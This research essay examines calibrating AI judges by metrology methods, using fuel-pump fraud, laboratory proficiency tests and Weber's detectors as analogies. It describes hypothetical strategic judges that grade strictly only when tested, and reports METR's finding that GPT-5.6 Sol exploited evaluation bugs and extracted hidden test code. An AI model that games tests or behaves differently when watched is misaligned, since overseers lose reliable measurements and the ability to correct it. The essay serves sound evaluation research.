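# Calibrating AI judges that may act strategically: where the comparison with measuring instruments fails

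## How measuring instruments are calibrated, and how the idea is applied to AI judges

An AI judge is an AI model that scores, ranks or approves the outputs of AI systems. Developers use AI judges because human graders are slow and expensive, while a language model can mark thousands of answers overnight. Judges also make mistakes, so anyone who uses their verdicts needs a way to find out how many they make and of what kind. One proposal borrows a method from metrology, the science of measurement. Developers would test the judge on cases with known answers, correct for the errors they find, then use the judge to test the next one. Metrologists developed this method for instruments such as balances, thermometers and fuel pumps, which have no stake in their readings. An AI judge might have a stake in its verdicts, and it might also be able to tell when someone is testing it. It is an open question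 how much of the method still works in that case.

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post by Anthropic, gives a current example of an AI judge used as a measuring instrument. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built a prototype "R&D Automation Index" to track how much of its AI research Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, or "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude reached AL4 for 26% of the measured work in August, up from under 1% in February.

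No instrument measures a figure like that directly. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how Anthropic went through Slack messages and other internal work records and had its own models rate the contribution of Anthropic's models. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Outsiders have a limited ability to check the ratings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had high-level access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which took up the same broad question, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

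The reliability of the 26% figure depends on the models' calibration, meaning how often their ratings match those a well-informed person would give the same work.

### Calibrating a scale

The usual definitions come from the OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), a dictionary that the International Organization of Legal Metrology and seven other international bodies maintain jointly. It defines calibration as two steps. The first establishes how an instrument's readings relate to trusted reference values, taking account of the uncertainty in both. The second uses that relation to turn later readings into results. For example, if a kitchen scale shows 1,004 g for a 1,000 g reference weight and 502 g for a 500 g one, it reads 0.4% high, so a bag of flour that shows 753 g weighs about 750 g. Changing the scale itself, such as by turning a screw until it shows 1,000 g for the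 1,000 g weight, is adjustment, which metrologists treat as a separate operation.

The reference weight is a measurement standard (often called a "reference standard"), an object that embodies a quantity with a stated value and uncertainty and serves as the reference for other measurements. Measurement uncertainty is a number that describes the spread of values one could reasonably attribute to the measured quantity, given the available information. Suppose the certificate gives the weight an uncertainty of 0.3 g, and the scale's readings scatter by 0.4 g when someone weighs the same object repeatedly. If the two errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 g.

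The certificate is credible because a laboratory compared the weight with a more accurate one, which another laboratory had compared with a still more accurate one, and so on up to a national institute's realisation of the kilogram. A result is metrologically traceable when a documented, unbroken chain of such calibrations links it to a reference. Each link adds uncertainty, so the flour's mass can't be known with less uncertainty than the masses of the weights in the chain. Instruments also drift with age, so their owners have them recalibrated.

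### The same procedure for a judge

Suppose an AI judge marks each answer as a pass or a fail. In place of reference weights it gets check items, cases with a trusted answer, which in practice usually means a human label. Two numbers then describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of truly incorrect answers that it fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use them to correct the judge's raw score ("LLM" stands for large language model). The formula is older than language models. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

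true pass rate = (raw pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For example, a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 might grade 100 answers, of which 50 are correct. It would pass 45 of the correct answers and 15 of the incorrect ones, since it rejects only 70% of those. The raw pass rate would therefore be 60%, and the formula recovers the true proportion of correct answers: (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%.

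This judge's error varies with the accuracy of the system being judged, so subtracting a constant can't correct it. A system that is right 20% of the time scores 42%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The raw score matches the true accuracy only at 75%. Systems below that score too high and systems above it score too low, so a real gap of 10 points between two systems shows up as 6.

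That shrinkage factor, 0.6, is the denominator of the formula and is known as Youden's J. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information about correctness. Because the correction divides by J, it enlarges any error in the raw rate. A sampling error of 3 points becomes 5 here, and would become 30 if J were 0.1.

Up to this point the parallel with the scale is close, but it is weakest at the top of the chain, where human labels take the place of reference weights. A reference weight comes with a stated uncertainty, whereas the formula treats a human label as exact, even though people who label answers make mistakes and disagree with each other. A judge calibrated on such labels is traceable at best to human opinion, and usually nobody has estimated how uncertain that opinion is.

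The formula can also be applied to Anthropic's index if each rating is simplified to a yes or no on whether the work was at AL4. Raters that wrongly put 10% of lesser work at AL4 would have reported about 10% in February even if Claude had led nothing. The February reading was under 1%, so the false-positive rate was at most roughly 1%. With the same error rates in August, a raw figure of 26% would imply a true share of at least 25%. That is fairly reassuring, but it assumes the same raters, the same procedure and especially the same kind of work. By August more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, so most of the work below AL4 was AL3 work, in which AI does large chunks under close human direction. AL3 work is much harder to distinguish from AL4 than AL1 work is. If February's work was lower on the scale, the false-positive rate could have risen by August without any change in the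 judge.

### When the correction can be trusted

According to Lee and colleagues, the formula requires the judge to have the same probability of passing a correct answer on the check items as on the items under evaluation, and likewise for an incorrect answer. The proportion of correct answers can differ between the two sets by any amount, which is an advantage over simpler corrections. For example, the judge above overstates by 10 points on a half-correct set. Subtracting 10 points from all its later scores would give 74% for the system whose true rate is 90%, while the formula gives 90%. Where the judge's errors depend on a feature such as answer length, Lee and colleagues propose estimating the error rates separately for each band of lengths, correcting within each band and then averaging.

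Even if the corrected score is unbiased, using the judge may not be worthwhile, because the correction needs human labels and those labels could simply be averaged instead. Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a judge must be for the corrected score to have lower variance than human labelling alone, given the same number of human labels. They estimated the error rates of current judges on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark in which people vote between pairs of chatbot answers. No judge they evaluated was accurate enough, though stronger judges came closer. The result covers only one benchmark and one estimator, and judges may well do better where correctness is easier to see. Still, it suggests caution about how many human labels a calibrated judge saves.

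Comparing two systems is harder than scoring one, because a judge's error rates may differ between them. The formula seems to allow measuring those rates once and applying them to every system the judge grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen on the biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of that gap were as follows:

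| Method | Estimated gap (Gemma minus Qwen) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Formula, one calibration for both models | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Formula, separate calibration for each model | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, separate calibration for each model | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

The shared calibration reverses the true order of the two models, with an interval far from zero. When both models get the same sensitivity and specificity, the corrected difference is just the raw difference divided by J. If the raw comparison puts the models in the wrong order, a shared correction therefore keeps that order and widens the gap, unless J is negative. Mistral Large had a J of 0.382 on Qwen's answers, which turns the raw difference of −0.127 into about −0.33. On Gemma's answers its J was 0.094, with an interval that included zero,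 so the judge may have done no better than chance there.

Separate calibration removes the false confidence, but the resulting interval is too wide to use. PPI++, the last method in the table, starts from the average of the human labels and uses the judge only to the extent that doing so reduces the variance. Here it gets the direction of the gap right but overstates its size.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each graded model, along with the difference between the two values, and weakening the claim if either looks bad. These checks would have given ample warning in biology. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied (a true gap of +0.003) and the difference in J was compatible with zero, yet the shared calibration still gave a confident estimate of −0.089. Fiedler also notes that the checks would not detect a difference between the judge's errors on the calibration responses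 and its errors on the responses in use. This limit matters more when the judge has something to gain.

One way to look for such a mismatch is to keep collecting a few trusted labels after calibration. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, calibrate a cheap judge on a small labelled sample, then use another small sample from each new system to test whether the corrected scores are right on average. If they aren't, the user recalibrates or declines to report a level. On 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five systems, the calibration carried over to ordinary variants of the original system. It failed for one deliberately set up to be unhelpful, where the corrected scores overstated quality by 0.31, and the audit detected the failure. Intervals computed from the uncorrected scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions.

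The trusted labels in that study came from GPT-5 rather than people, so the traceability chain ends at another AI model. The experiment is still good evidence that a cheap judge can be made to track an expensive one.

### Why people want judges to calibrate judges

Using GPT-5 as the reference was a practical choice, and the pressure to use a model instead of human labels is growing. Estimating a sensitivity near 0.9 to within 3 points, at 95% confidence, takes about 380 correct answers with human labels. Estimating a specificity near 0.7 with the same precision takes about 900 incorrect ones. One judge therefore needs nearly 1,300 labels for one kind of task, and Fiedler's evidence suggests that each system in a comparison needs its own set.

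Human review is scarce relative to the volume of work. About 30,000 AI agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, as Raj reports, and the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions from that month. Its offline monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reach a person, according to Mint. Those 50 can't calibrate the monitor by themselves, because they are only the highest-priority cases. They can reveal some false alarms but not the problems the monitor failed to flag. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has also become the constraint on code at Anthropic as Claude writes more of it. More reviewers would help only with work they can assess, and a person may have no trusted answer to give for a long proof or a large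 change to unfamiliar software.

In bootstrapped calibration, judges that people already accept as reliable supply the reference answers for calibrating judges that people cannot check directly. People would label what they can and calibrate a first judge on those labels. That judge would then grade the check items used to calibrate a second judge on work that is harder or more plentiful. Investigators did something similar when they used crude thermometers to build better ones, a process the philosopher Hasok Chang calls epistemic iteration. The hope is that a modest number of human labels could support a series of calibrations that extends to work no human has graded.

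## What a calibration check assumes about the instrument

Every step in bootstrapped calibration repeats the same inference: the judge did well on the check items, so people can trust its verdicts in use. Hospitals make this inference about thermometers and seldom spell out what it takes for granted. It depends on four premises:

1. Resemblance: the check items are like the items that the judge grades in use.
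2. Transfer: the judge responds to the same kind of item in the same way during a check and in use. This is the transfer condition.
3. Independence: the judge's errors do not depend on the interests of the systems it grades, or on the errors of other judges.
4. Slow change: the judge changes slowly enough for periodic checks to reveal it.

If any of these assumptions is false, the check may still give accurate figures for the check items, but they may not describe the judge's ordinary work.

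### Why the premises are safe for a thermometer

A clinic needs its thermometers to be right between about 35 and 42 °C. It can test them at a few temperatures in that range and rely on the readings in between, because the liquid in the tube expands smoothly as it warms. Such a check assumes that the link between reading and quantity also holds for objects outside the calibration set, a requirement that Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, calls inductive projectibility. A ruler meets it because it is rigid, so the mark that matches a standard inch will match any other one-inch object. Temperatures also differ only in being higher or lower, so it is easy to tell how close a new one is to those already tested. Pieces of writing or code differ in length, subject, difficulty and the kind of mistake they contain, and nobody knows in advance which of these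 differences affect a given AI judge. Easy work is also easier to label, so check items tend to be easier than the work the judge will face.

The transfer condition holds for a thermometer because heat flows into it from a calibration bath in the same way as from a patient. The purpose of the measurement cannot physically affect the thermometer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) quotes the philosopher Robert Ackermann, who considered it an advantage that instruments cannot change theories. An instrument that reads 2 when exposed to some phenomenon will go on reading 2, whatever people come to believe about the phenomenon. A language model, by contrast, computes its verdict from all the text it receives, including the instructions, the formatting and any hint about who will use the result. If some of that text indicates that a check is under way, the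 purpose of the measurement becomes one of the inputs.

In metrology, an influence quantity is a condition that alters a reading without being the thing measured, such as the humidity around a balance. *Robustness of multidimensional calibrations* (Roger, 2010), which deals with instruments that record spectra, explains that users can correct for an influence they cannot control as long as they can measure it. The worst case is an influence they can neither control nor measure. A judge's estimate of whether it is facing a check comes close to that case. Developers can control some of the cues, but they can't fully control what a capable model infers from the rest and have no dependable way to measure the estimate.

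Independence is also easy to defend for a thermometer. A patient who wants a day off work can heat it on a radiator, but he can't change how the liquid expands. Instruments of different designs also rarely share an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia article describes the philosopher Ian Hacking's argument that it would be a preposterous coincidence if physically different microscopes all showed biologists the same false pattern of small dense bodies in cells. But AI judges read text that the graded systems wrote, and a system that benefits from a high score may have learned to write whatever raises it. Two judges may also have learned from much the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between an optical and an electron microscope.

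Physical instruments change, usually through gradual processes that metrologists understand. Boyd's *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* describes the platinum-alloy cylinder whose mass defined the kilogram from 1889 to 2019. Handling could scuff it, contaminants from the air could add mass, and cleaning could remove some of that added mass. Metrologists noticed the problem by comparing the cylinder with other prototypes, and occasional comparisons were enough because the changes were slow. The model behind an AI judge, however, can change overnight when a developer updates it. A judge that responds to its situation could also grade differently from one item to the next without any change to the model, and monthly checks would show no change in the instrument.

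### Collins and Franklin on Weber's detector

Physicists once argued at length about the transfer condition for an instrument with no goals. Around 1970 the American physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves, ripples in spacetime that no one had observed before. His detectors were heavy metal bars that should ring very faintly when a wave passes. Six other experiments found nothing. The physicists could not settle who was right by testing the detectors on a known gravitational wave, because they had no way to produce a suitable one.

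The sociologist Harry Collins made this episode his main example of the "experimenters' regress". Franklin (1999), in *How to Avoid the Experimenters’ Regress*, summarises the regress as a circle: a correct outcome is one that comes from a good apparatus, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome. Collins argued that calibration, which might break the circle by testing the apparatus on something other than the disputed signal, assumes that the test signal acts on the apparatus as the unknown signal does. In a passage that Boyd quotes, Collins says this is hardly an assumption at all for someone calibrating a voltmeter with known voltages, because "a voltage is a voltage is a voltage". Weber and his critics had to use a substitute signal, and whether it acted on a bar as a gravitational wave would was open to dispute.

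Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, held that the evidence was good enough to settle the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia article, which he wrote with Slobodan Perović, describes how the critics injected acoustic pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. Weber's apparatus failed to detect such pulses. According to Franklin, the crucial difference was that Weber searched his data with a nonlinear algorithm and the critics used a linear one. Weber replied that real gravitational-wave pulses might be longer than expected and that his algorithm was better at finding long pulses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*. The critics therefore ran his algorithm on their own data and also searched specifically for long pulses, but found nothing either way. Weber's work had other problems, including a programming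 error that created false coincidences between his two detectors. He also once reported coincidences between recordings that were four hours apart.

Collins maintains that none of this had to end the argument. Weber could have kept arguing by denying that the injected pulses were a fair stand-in for gravitational waves. He could even have rejected a closer substitute, a rotating dumbbell whose gravity tugs on the bar, because a nearby moving mass does not produce the same effect as a distant wave. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2016) argues that negative results were only part of what defeated Weber's claim, and that certain scientists also worked hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent. He says he does not think the critics were irrational.

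By then Collins and Franklin did not disagree by much. In a joint 2016 publication, which Boyd cites, Collins accepted that the kind of evidence Franklin describes is necessary for establishing a new phenomenon, though he thought it insufficient in deep disputes. Franklin says that such evidence gives good reasons for belief but no guarantee. He regards the gravitational-wave case as atypical, since it is usually obvious that the substitute signal is adequate, and when it isn't obvious, physicists make a considerable effort to show it. On both accounts, the claim that a calibration transfers needs support whenever the check differs noticeably from the instrument's actual use.

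Franklin's approach can be applied to an AI judge. Weber's defence named a specific property, the length of the pulse, so his critics could look for it. Developers who suspect that a judge is stricter with exam-style formatting can likewise present the same answers in two formats and compare the verdicts. But they have no way to complete the list of properties that might affect the judge's verdicts. Boyd reports the philosopher Eran Tal's example of a caliper, which metrologists calibrate more accurately by modelling influences such as the roughness of the contact and the temperature of the workpiece. The model also helps them decide which influences to ignore. Nobody has a comparably detailed model of how a large language model reaches a verdict. The judge could be responding to any regularity that separates checks from ordinary work, including one that no person has noticed, and it might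 recognise the comparison of formats as a check too.

Later gravitational-wave researchers did hide tests from the people analysing the data. Collins describes two exercises, the "Equinox Event" and "Big Dog", in which analysts worked on fake data without knowing it was fake, because they might have treated a signal differently if they had known. The detector required no such precaution, because its response to a signal doesn't depend on whether the signal is part of a test.

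Perović (2017) takes a third position in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*. Physicists at the collider calibrate the detectors in place, with procedures closely tied to the measurements, so they cannot fully validate the instrument before looking at results. Perović denies that this brings back the experimenter's regress. His argument is encouraging for anyone who wants to calibrate an AI judge on samples of its real workload, but the detectors respond to particles by physical processes that do not depend on whether a run is for calibration or measurement.

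A judge that is lenient only in use is a problem even if no check reveals the difference, because the faulty code it approves will still fail when someone runs it. The transfer condition is therefore a factual claim about the judge, and people can sometimes test it by following up approved work. In contrast, no experiment could test whether a measuring rod keeps its length when moved, because a force that distorted every object equally as people carried it around would leave no trace. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) explains that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach therefore treated the rod's constant length as a rule that people adopt, neither true nor false.

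### Whether the judge measures the right thing

A judge that behaves identically in checks and in use may still be measuring the wrong quantity. Jalloh introduces this problem with two medical thermometers, one placed under the tongue and one that reads infrared light from the forehead. They rely on different physical processes, which raises the question of how anyone can establish that both measure internal body temperature.

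On Tal's account, which Jalloh sets out, calibrating one procedure against another succeeds under three conditions. People model both as measuring the same quantity, they correct each for its systematic errors (errors that persist however often one repeats the measurement), and the corrected results agree within the stated limits. Tal argues that nobody can establish any one of these conditions without relying on the other two. Suppose the forehead thermometer reads half a degree lower than the oral one. The difference is an error only if both should give the same temperature. Otherwise both readings could be correct, one for the skin and the other for the mouth. Tal calls the premise that both procedures measure the same quantity the common-quantity assumption, and he thinks people have to make it before they can test for agreement.

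Jalloh thinks they can sometimes do better. Physical quantities have dimensions, such as mass, length or force per area, and two quantities can be the same only if their dimensions match. If the models of two pressure gauges imply different dimensions, the gauges do not measure a common quantity, however well their readings agree. Matching dimensions are evidence for the assumption from outside Tal's circle, but they don't prove it, since torque and energy are different quantities with the same dimensions.

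Likewise, an AI judge may respond to how convincing an answer sounds when the user wants to know whether it is correct. On easy check items, the convincing answers are usually the correct ones, so the judge's verdicts agree well with the human labels. Well-written wrong answers, which are convincing but incorrect, may be rare among the check items and common in difficult work. Jalloh describes the same danger when scientists extend a measurement scale. A new instrument may agree with an old one wherever both work, but have a systematic error at extremes that only the new one can reach, where there is nothing to compare it with. Checking dimensions can't reveal the judge's error, because the share of answers that are correct and the share that are convincing are both proportions without units. Detecting it requires check items chosen so that correctness and convincingness differ, such as fluent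 answers with a known mistake.

### What a broken transfer condition costs

The judge in the earlier example passed 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones on the check items. Suppose that in use it still passes 90% of correct answers but passes 50% of incorrect ones, and that it grades a system that is right 25% of the time. For every 100 answers it grades, it passes on average 22.5 of the 25 correct ones and 37.5 of the 75 incorrect ones, a raw pass rate of 60%. With the error rates from the check, the correction formula converts that 60% to an estimated accuracy of 50%, double the true figure.

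When only the false-pass rate changes, the size of the mistake is easy to work out:

overstatement = (false-pass rate in use − false-pass rate in checks) × (1 − true pass rate) / J

Here J is Youden's J from the check, which is 0.6, so the overstatement is 0.2 × 0.75 / 0.6 = 0.25. The middle factor is the share of answers that are wrong, so bad systems benefit most. A system that is right 90% of the time would get a corrected score of about 93%, while one that is never right would get about 33%.

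Adding check items would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. With the nearly 1,300 human labels estimated earlier and 1,000 graded answers, the 95% interval around the corrected score of 50% would already run from about 44% to 56%. The problem can't be detected from the verdicts either, because a raw rate of 60% could come from a system that is correct half the time and a judge that behaves as it did in the check, or from a system that is correct a quarter of the time and a more lenient judge. The error is apparent from the formula only if the raw rate falls clearly below 30% or above 90%, which would put the corrected score below zero or above 100%.

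### Unrepresentative tests, cue-sensitive judges and strategic judges

Suppose developers discover the rise from 30% to 50%, perhaps because people labelled a sample of the graded work. They could not infer the cause from the rise alone. One useful experiment is to resubmit the incorrect answers from ordinary work as check items.

If the judge passes 50% of them again, the original check was merely unrepresentative. The judge treats the same mistakes the same way wherever they appear, so the transfer condition holds. Resemblance failed because the mistakes in real work are harder to spot than those in the original check. Developers can fix this by drawing check items from real work or by estimating error rates separately for each kind of mistake.

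If the judge passes only 30% of the same answers when they arrive as check items, its verdicts depend on context unrelated to the answers. Such a judge is cue-sensitive, whatever the cause. Exam-style formatting may have appeared alongside strict marking in the model's training text, or the long logs around real work may make mistakes harder to spot. In cases like these, developers can give check items the same format and surroundings as ordinary work, and the error rates should then match.

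An instrument is strategic if its readings depend on what they will lead to, which can make them differ during a check. This definition doesn't require a mind, so it includes a fuel pump rigged to give full measure only during inspections. A strategic judge might pass bad work because approval leads to an outcome it favours, but mark strictly during checks because developers would replace it after a poor result. Matching the format of checks to that of ordinary use may then achieve little, because the judge's behaviour depends on whether its verdict will have consequences, and formatting is only one clue to that. If developers remove that clue, the judge can still use others, such as an unusually tidy task or a familiar benchmark question.

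To tell a strategic judge from one that merely reacts to surface cues, an experimenter can vary the format of the prompt and the stated consequences of the grade separately. Some prompts would say that a failing grade leads developers to retrain the graded system, and others that nobody will act on the grade, each in several formats. Verdicts that change with the stated consequences in every format would support a strategic explanation, while verdicts that change only with the format would count against it. Neither result is conclusive, because a model could have learned to be lenient after sentences about high stakes without pursuing any goal, and a strategic judge might not believe what the prompt says. A strategic judge might also have shown no gap so far if none of its verdicts has yet affected an outcome it favours.

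### Strategic judges and strategic test subjects

A system under test can also cause a false reading itself, even when the scoring procedure works as designed. METR (2026) ran into this in June when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The evaluation used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

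The model often cheated, meaning that it exploited bugs in the evaluation environment or used strategies that the task disallows (METR's definition). In one task it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, though METR believes that prompts and task wording also affect the rate.

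The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats those runs. Its usual rule counts them as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, about 24 times as long and well outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but also removes all the data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, but METR says their review changed none of its conclusions.

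Nothing in this result suggests that the scoring was strategic. A hidden test gives identical submissions the same result every time, regardless of how the score will be used. The independence premise failed, because the false passes occurred where the model had found a way to cause them. The same premise failed for the patient with the radiator, even though the thermometer worked properly. Calibrating the tests on ordinary wrong solutions would not have predicted these false passes, because such solutions contain no exploits.

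The remedies also differ. When a test subject acts strategically, evaluators can read the record of what it did, fix the loophole and decide how to score the affected runs. METR had the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning text the model produces before acting, and could see much of the misconduct. A strategic judge could give a false verdict on a submission that contains no exploit, so evaluators who searched the test subject's record would find nothing wrong.

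Both problems can occur in one evaluation, particularly if an AI judge decides which runs involved cheating. A judge that excused every such run would raise METR's figure from 11.3 hours to more than 270, with no change to the tasks. METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial situational awareness and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR was somewhat reassured by how overt the misconduct was, but said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to evade detection.

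## Fuel pumps and laboratories that performed better when tested

Metrologists already have experience with readings that are right in tests and wrong in use. A fuel pump's owner has an interest in how much fuel a driver gets, and someone acting for the owner can alter the pump. Staff who run instruments in clinical laboratories know that a poor result in an official test can bring penalties. In such cases the instruments themselves have no goals, but the people who own or run them do, and those people are part of the arrangement that produces the reading.

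### Mepco's fuel pumps

In 1995 drivers in southern California began to complain that stations owned by Mepco Oil had cheated them. The Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Make Sure Drivers Get Their Fair Share at the Pumps* describes how county inspectors responded with their standard test. They pumped what the display showed as five or ten gallons into a calibrated vessel and measured the actual amount. The tolerance is about 0.5%, or three ounces in five gallons. The pumps passed, but the complaints continued.

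After months of undercover work, investigators pumped random amounts instead and found that the pumps delivered 7% to 25% less than the display showed. County authorities accused four men, two of them Mepco employees, of reprogramming the chips that controlled 140 pumps at 12 stations. The Christian Science Monitor's *Keeping Tabs on Weights and Measures That Don't Add Up* reports that the altered circuit boards also gave full measure at one gallon, another amount inspectors routinely tested. Prosecutors estimated that drivers had lost about $1 million. Mepco and its president settled a civil suit for $640,000 without admitting liability.

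The pumps responded to the amount of fuel sold and couldn't detect an inspector, so a driver who happened to buy exactly ten gallons presumably got ten gallons. The program had no advance information about where a driver would stop, so it probably dispensed too little fuel and then made up the difference as the display approached each test amount.

No number of repeated tests at the standard five gallons would have revealed the error at 7.3 gallons. Testing random amounts exposed the fault easily, because even the smallest reported shortfall was about 14 times the tolerance. Whoever programmed the chips could not know which amounts an inspector would choose, so to pass reliably the pump would have had to be accurate at all of them.

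The complaints were useful because they did not depend on the inspectors' method. Drivers can roughly check a pump's reading against the room left in their tank. Philip Livesey, who ran the county's inspections, told the Los Angeles Times that a typical caller always fills up at a quarter full and needs 12 gallons, but today needed 13. Sometimes the fuel gauge is just inexact. A pump running 7% short would have led to the same call, since it would have displayed 12.9 gallons after delivering 12. Inspectors therefore could not tell from a single complaint whether the cause was fraud or a bad gauge. But bad gauges affect customers of every station, so repeated complaints about one company's stations are much stronger evidence of fraud than a single complaint.

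Complaints probably would not have exposed a more modest scheme. A pump running 2% short would be well outside the tolerance, but it would display only about 12.2 gallons for the same fill, and few drivers would notice.

Questioning station staff might not have helped either. A deputy district attorney told The Christian Science Monitor that the scheme didn't need station managers' cooperation, and that quite possibly nobody at the stations knew the pumps gave short measure.

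### Laboratories that know which samples are tests

People rig fuel pumps on purpose, but performance can differ between tests and ordinary work without anyone intending to cheat. In proficiency testing, an outside organiser sends laboratories samples whose correct results it knows, and scores their answers. In most programmes, which are called open, the organiser labels the samples as tests and announces the schedule in advance. In a blind test, the organiser disguises the samples as ordinary work.

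Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, compared open and blind testing on the same pools of blood. They sent portions of up to 72 pools to up to 42 certified laboratories, both openly and disguised as patient specimens. A result was unacceptable if it missed the target by more than 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10%, whichever was greater. By that standard, 17.7% of the blind results were unacceptable, against 4.5% of the open ones. Using the open figure as the error rate for patients would therefore have understated it by a factor of about four.

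Because both sets came from the same pools, easier test samples cannot explain the gap. The transfer condition failed because the laboratories handled the same blood differently when they knew it was a test. Parsons and colleagues conclude that about 60% of clinical laboratories make special efforts on open samples. Special effort could mean measuring a sample twice or giving it to the most experienced analyst. However, the study compared results and did not observe people working, and some of the extra errors may have come from the routine reception and record-keeping of disguised specimens.

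The same researchers judged that most of the differences were clinically insignificant and unlikely to change whether a laboratory passed. That is plausible, because a result can fall just outside the limit without affecting a patient's treatment. But their figures for individual laboratories show that the open test, though fair for most, was seriously misleading for a few. In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories did significantly worse on the blind samples. Six of these might still have passed. But seven laboratories, about a third of the 22, passed the open test and scored below the 80% pass mark on blind samples, and two of the seven had discrepancies large enough to prompt further investigation.

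Part of a gap like this can also come from test samples that don't resemble ordinary ones. *Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing* (Reilly, 1999) compared how accurately 188 New York State laboratories identified fungi in open tests between 1982 and 1994 with how accurately 88 of them identified the same fungi in patient specimens in 1989 and 1991. Error rates were similar for the yeast *Candida albicans*, but for *Candida tropicalis*, *Candida glabrata* and other common disease-causing fungi, they were significantly higher on the patient specimens.

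Reilly suggests that the difference may be partly due to the test samples, which were ideal examples of each organism grown under the best conditions. A fungus from a patient may be harder to recognise however carefully the analyst works. The lack of a gap for *Candida albicans* doesn't show how much of the difference came from extra care, since extra care would add little if routine methods already identify that species reliably. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to send laboratories the same specimens both as tests and as routine samples, as in the blood-lead study.

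A 2023 firearms test shows how much the choice of material can affect results, even when everyone knows it is a test. Forensic examiners compare marks on bullets to decide whether the same gun fired them. Collaborative Testing Services, a large commercial provider of tests for examiners, usually reports error rates of 1% or less. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) analyses the 2023 test, in which none of the four questioned bullets came from the known gun and one came from an obviously different type of gun. On the other three, 19.2% of responses were false matches and nearly half were inconclusive.

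The examiners' professional association investigated and blamed the examiners' decisions, saying that some had misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusive results and some had let irrelevant information influence them. Scurich and Albright put more weight on how the profession designs its tests and trains its examiners. On either account, years of error rates near 1% had left courts with little warning of how examiners would perform on harder comparisons. Scurich and Albright liken proficiency tests to calibration checks on an instrument, where passing does not guarantee accuracy in the field but failing undermines any claim to it.

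### Disguising a test

If labelled tests change behaviour, the obvious remedy is to stop labelling them. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how much work this took at the Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police. From 2015 a separate quality division created mock cases and sent them in as ordinary evidence. Staff invented names and birth dates for fictitious suspects, picked real street addresses from online maps and obtained incident numbers from the police records system close to the date of the supposed offence. For drink-driving cases they bought blood with a known alcohol content, removed the vendor's labels and made up driving licence numbers. Analysts could see who had requested each examination, so the quality division also needed police officers to make the requests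 or let it use their names.

The blind tests did not cover the whole system. Staff supplied the fingerprints for the mock cases, and the laboratory registers staff prints in state and federal databases, where a search could have revealed the test. The quality division therefore used only property and other non-violent crimes. Examiners search prints from those crimes only in a local database, where the division had entered the volunteers under aliases. The division also kept mock DNA profiles out of the national database, so that step was not tested.

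By the end of 2018 the division had submitted 973 blind samples, and the laboratory had completed 901. Analysts recognised 51 of them as tests. This is good evidence that disguise can work at scale, although the count would miss any mock case that an analyst recognised but didn't report.

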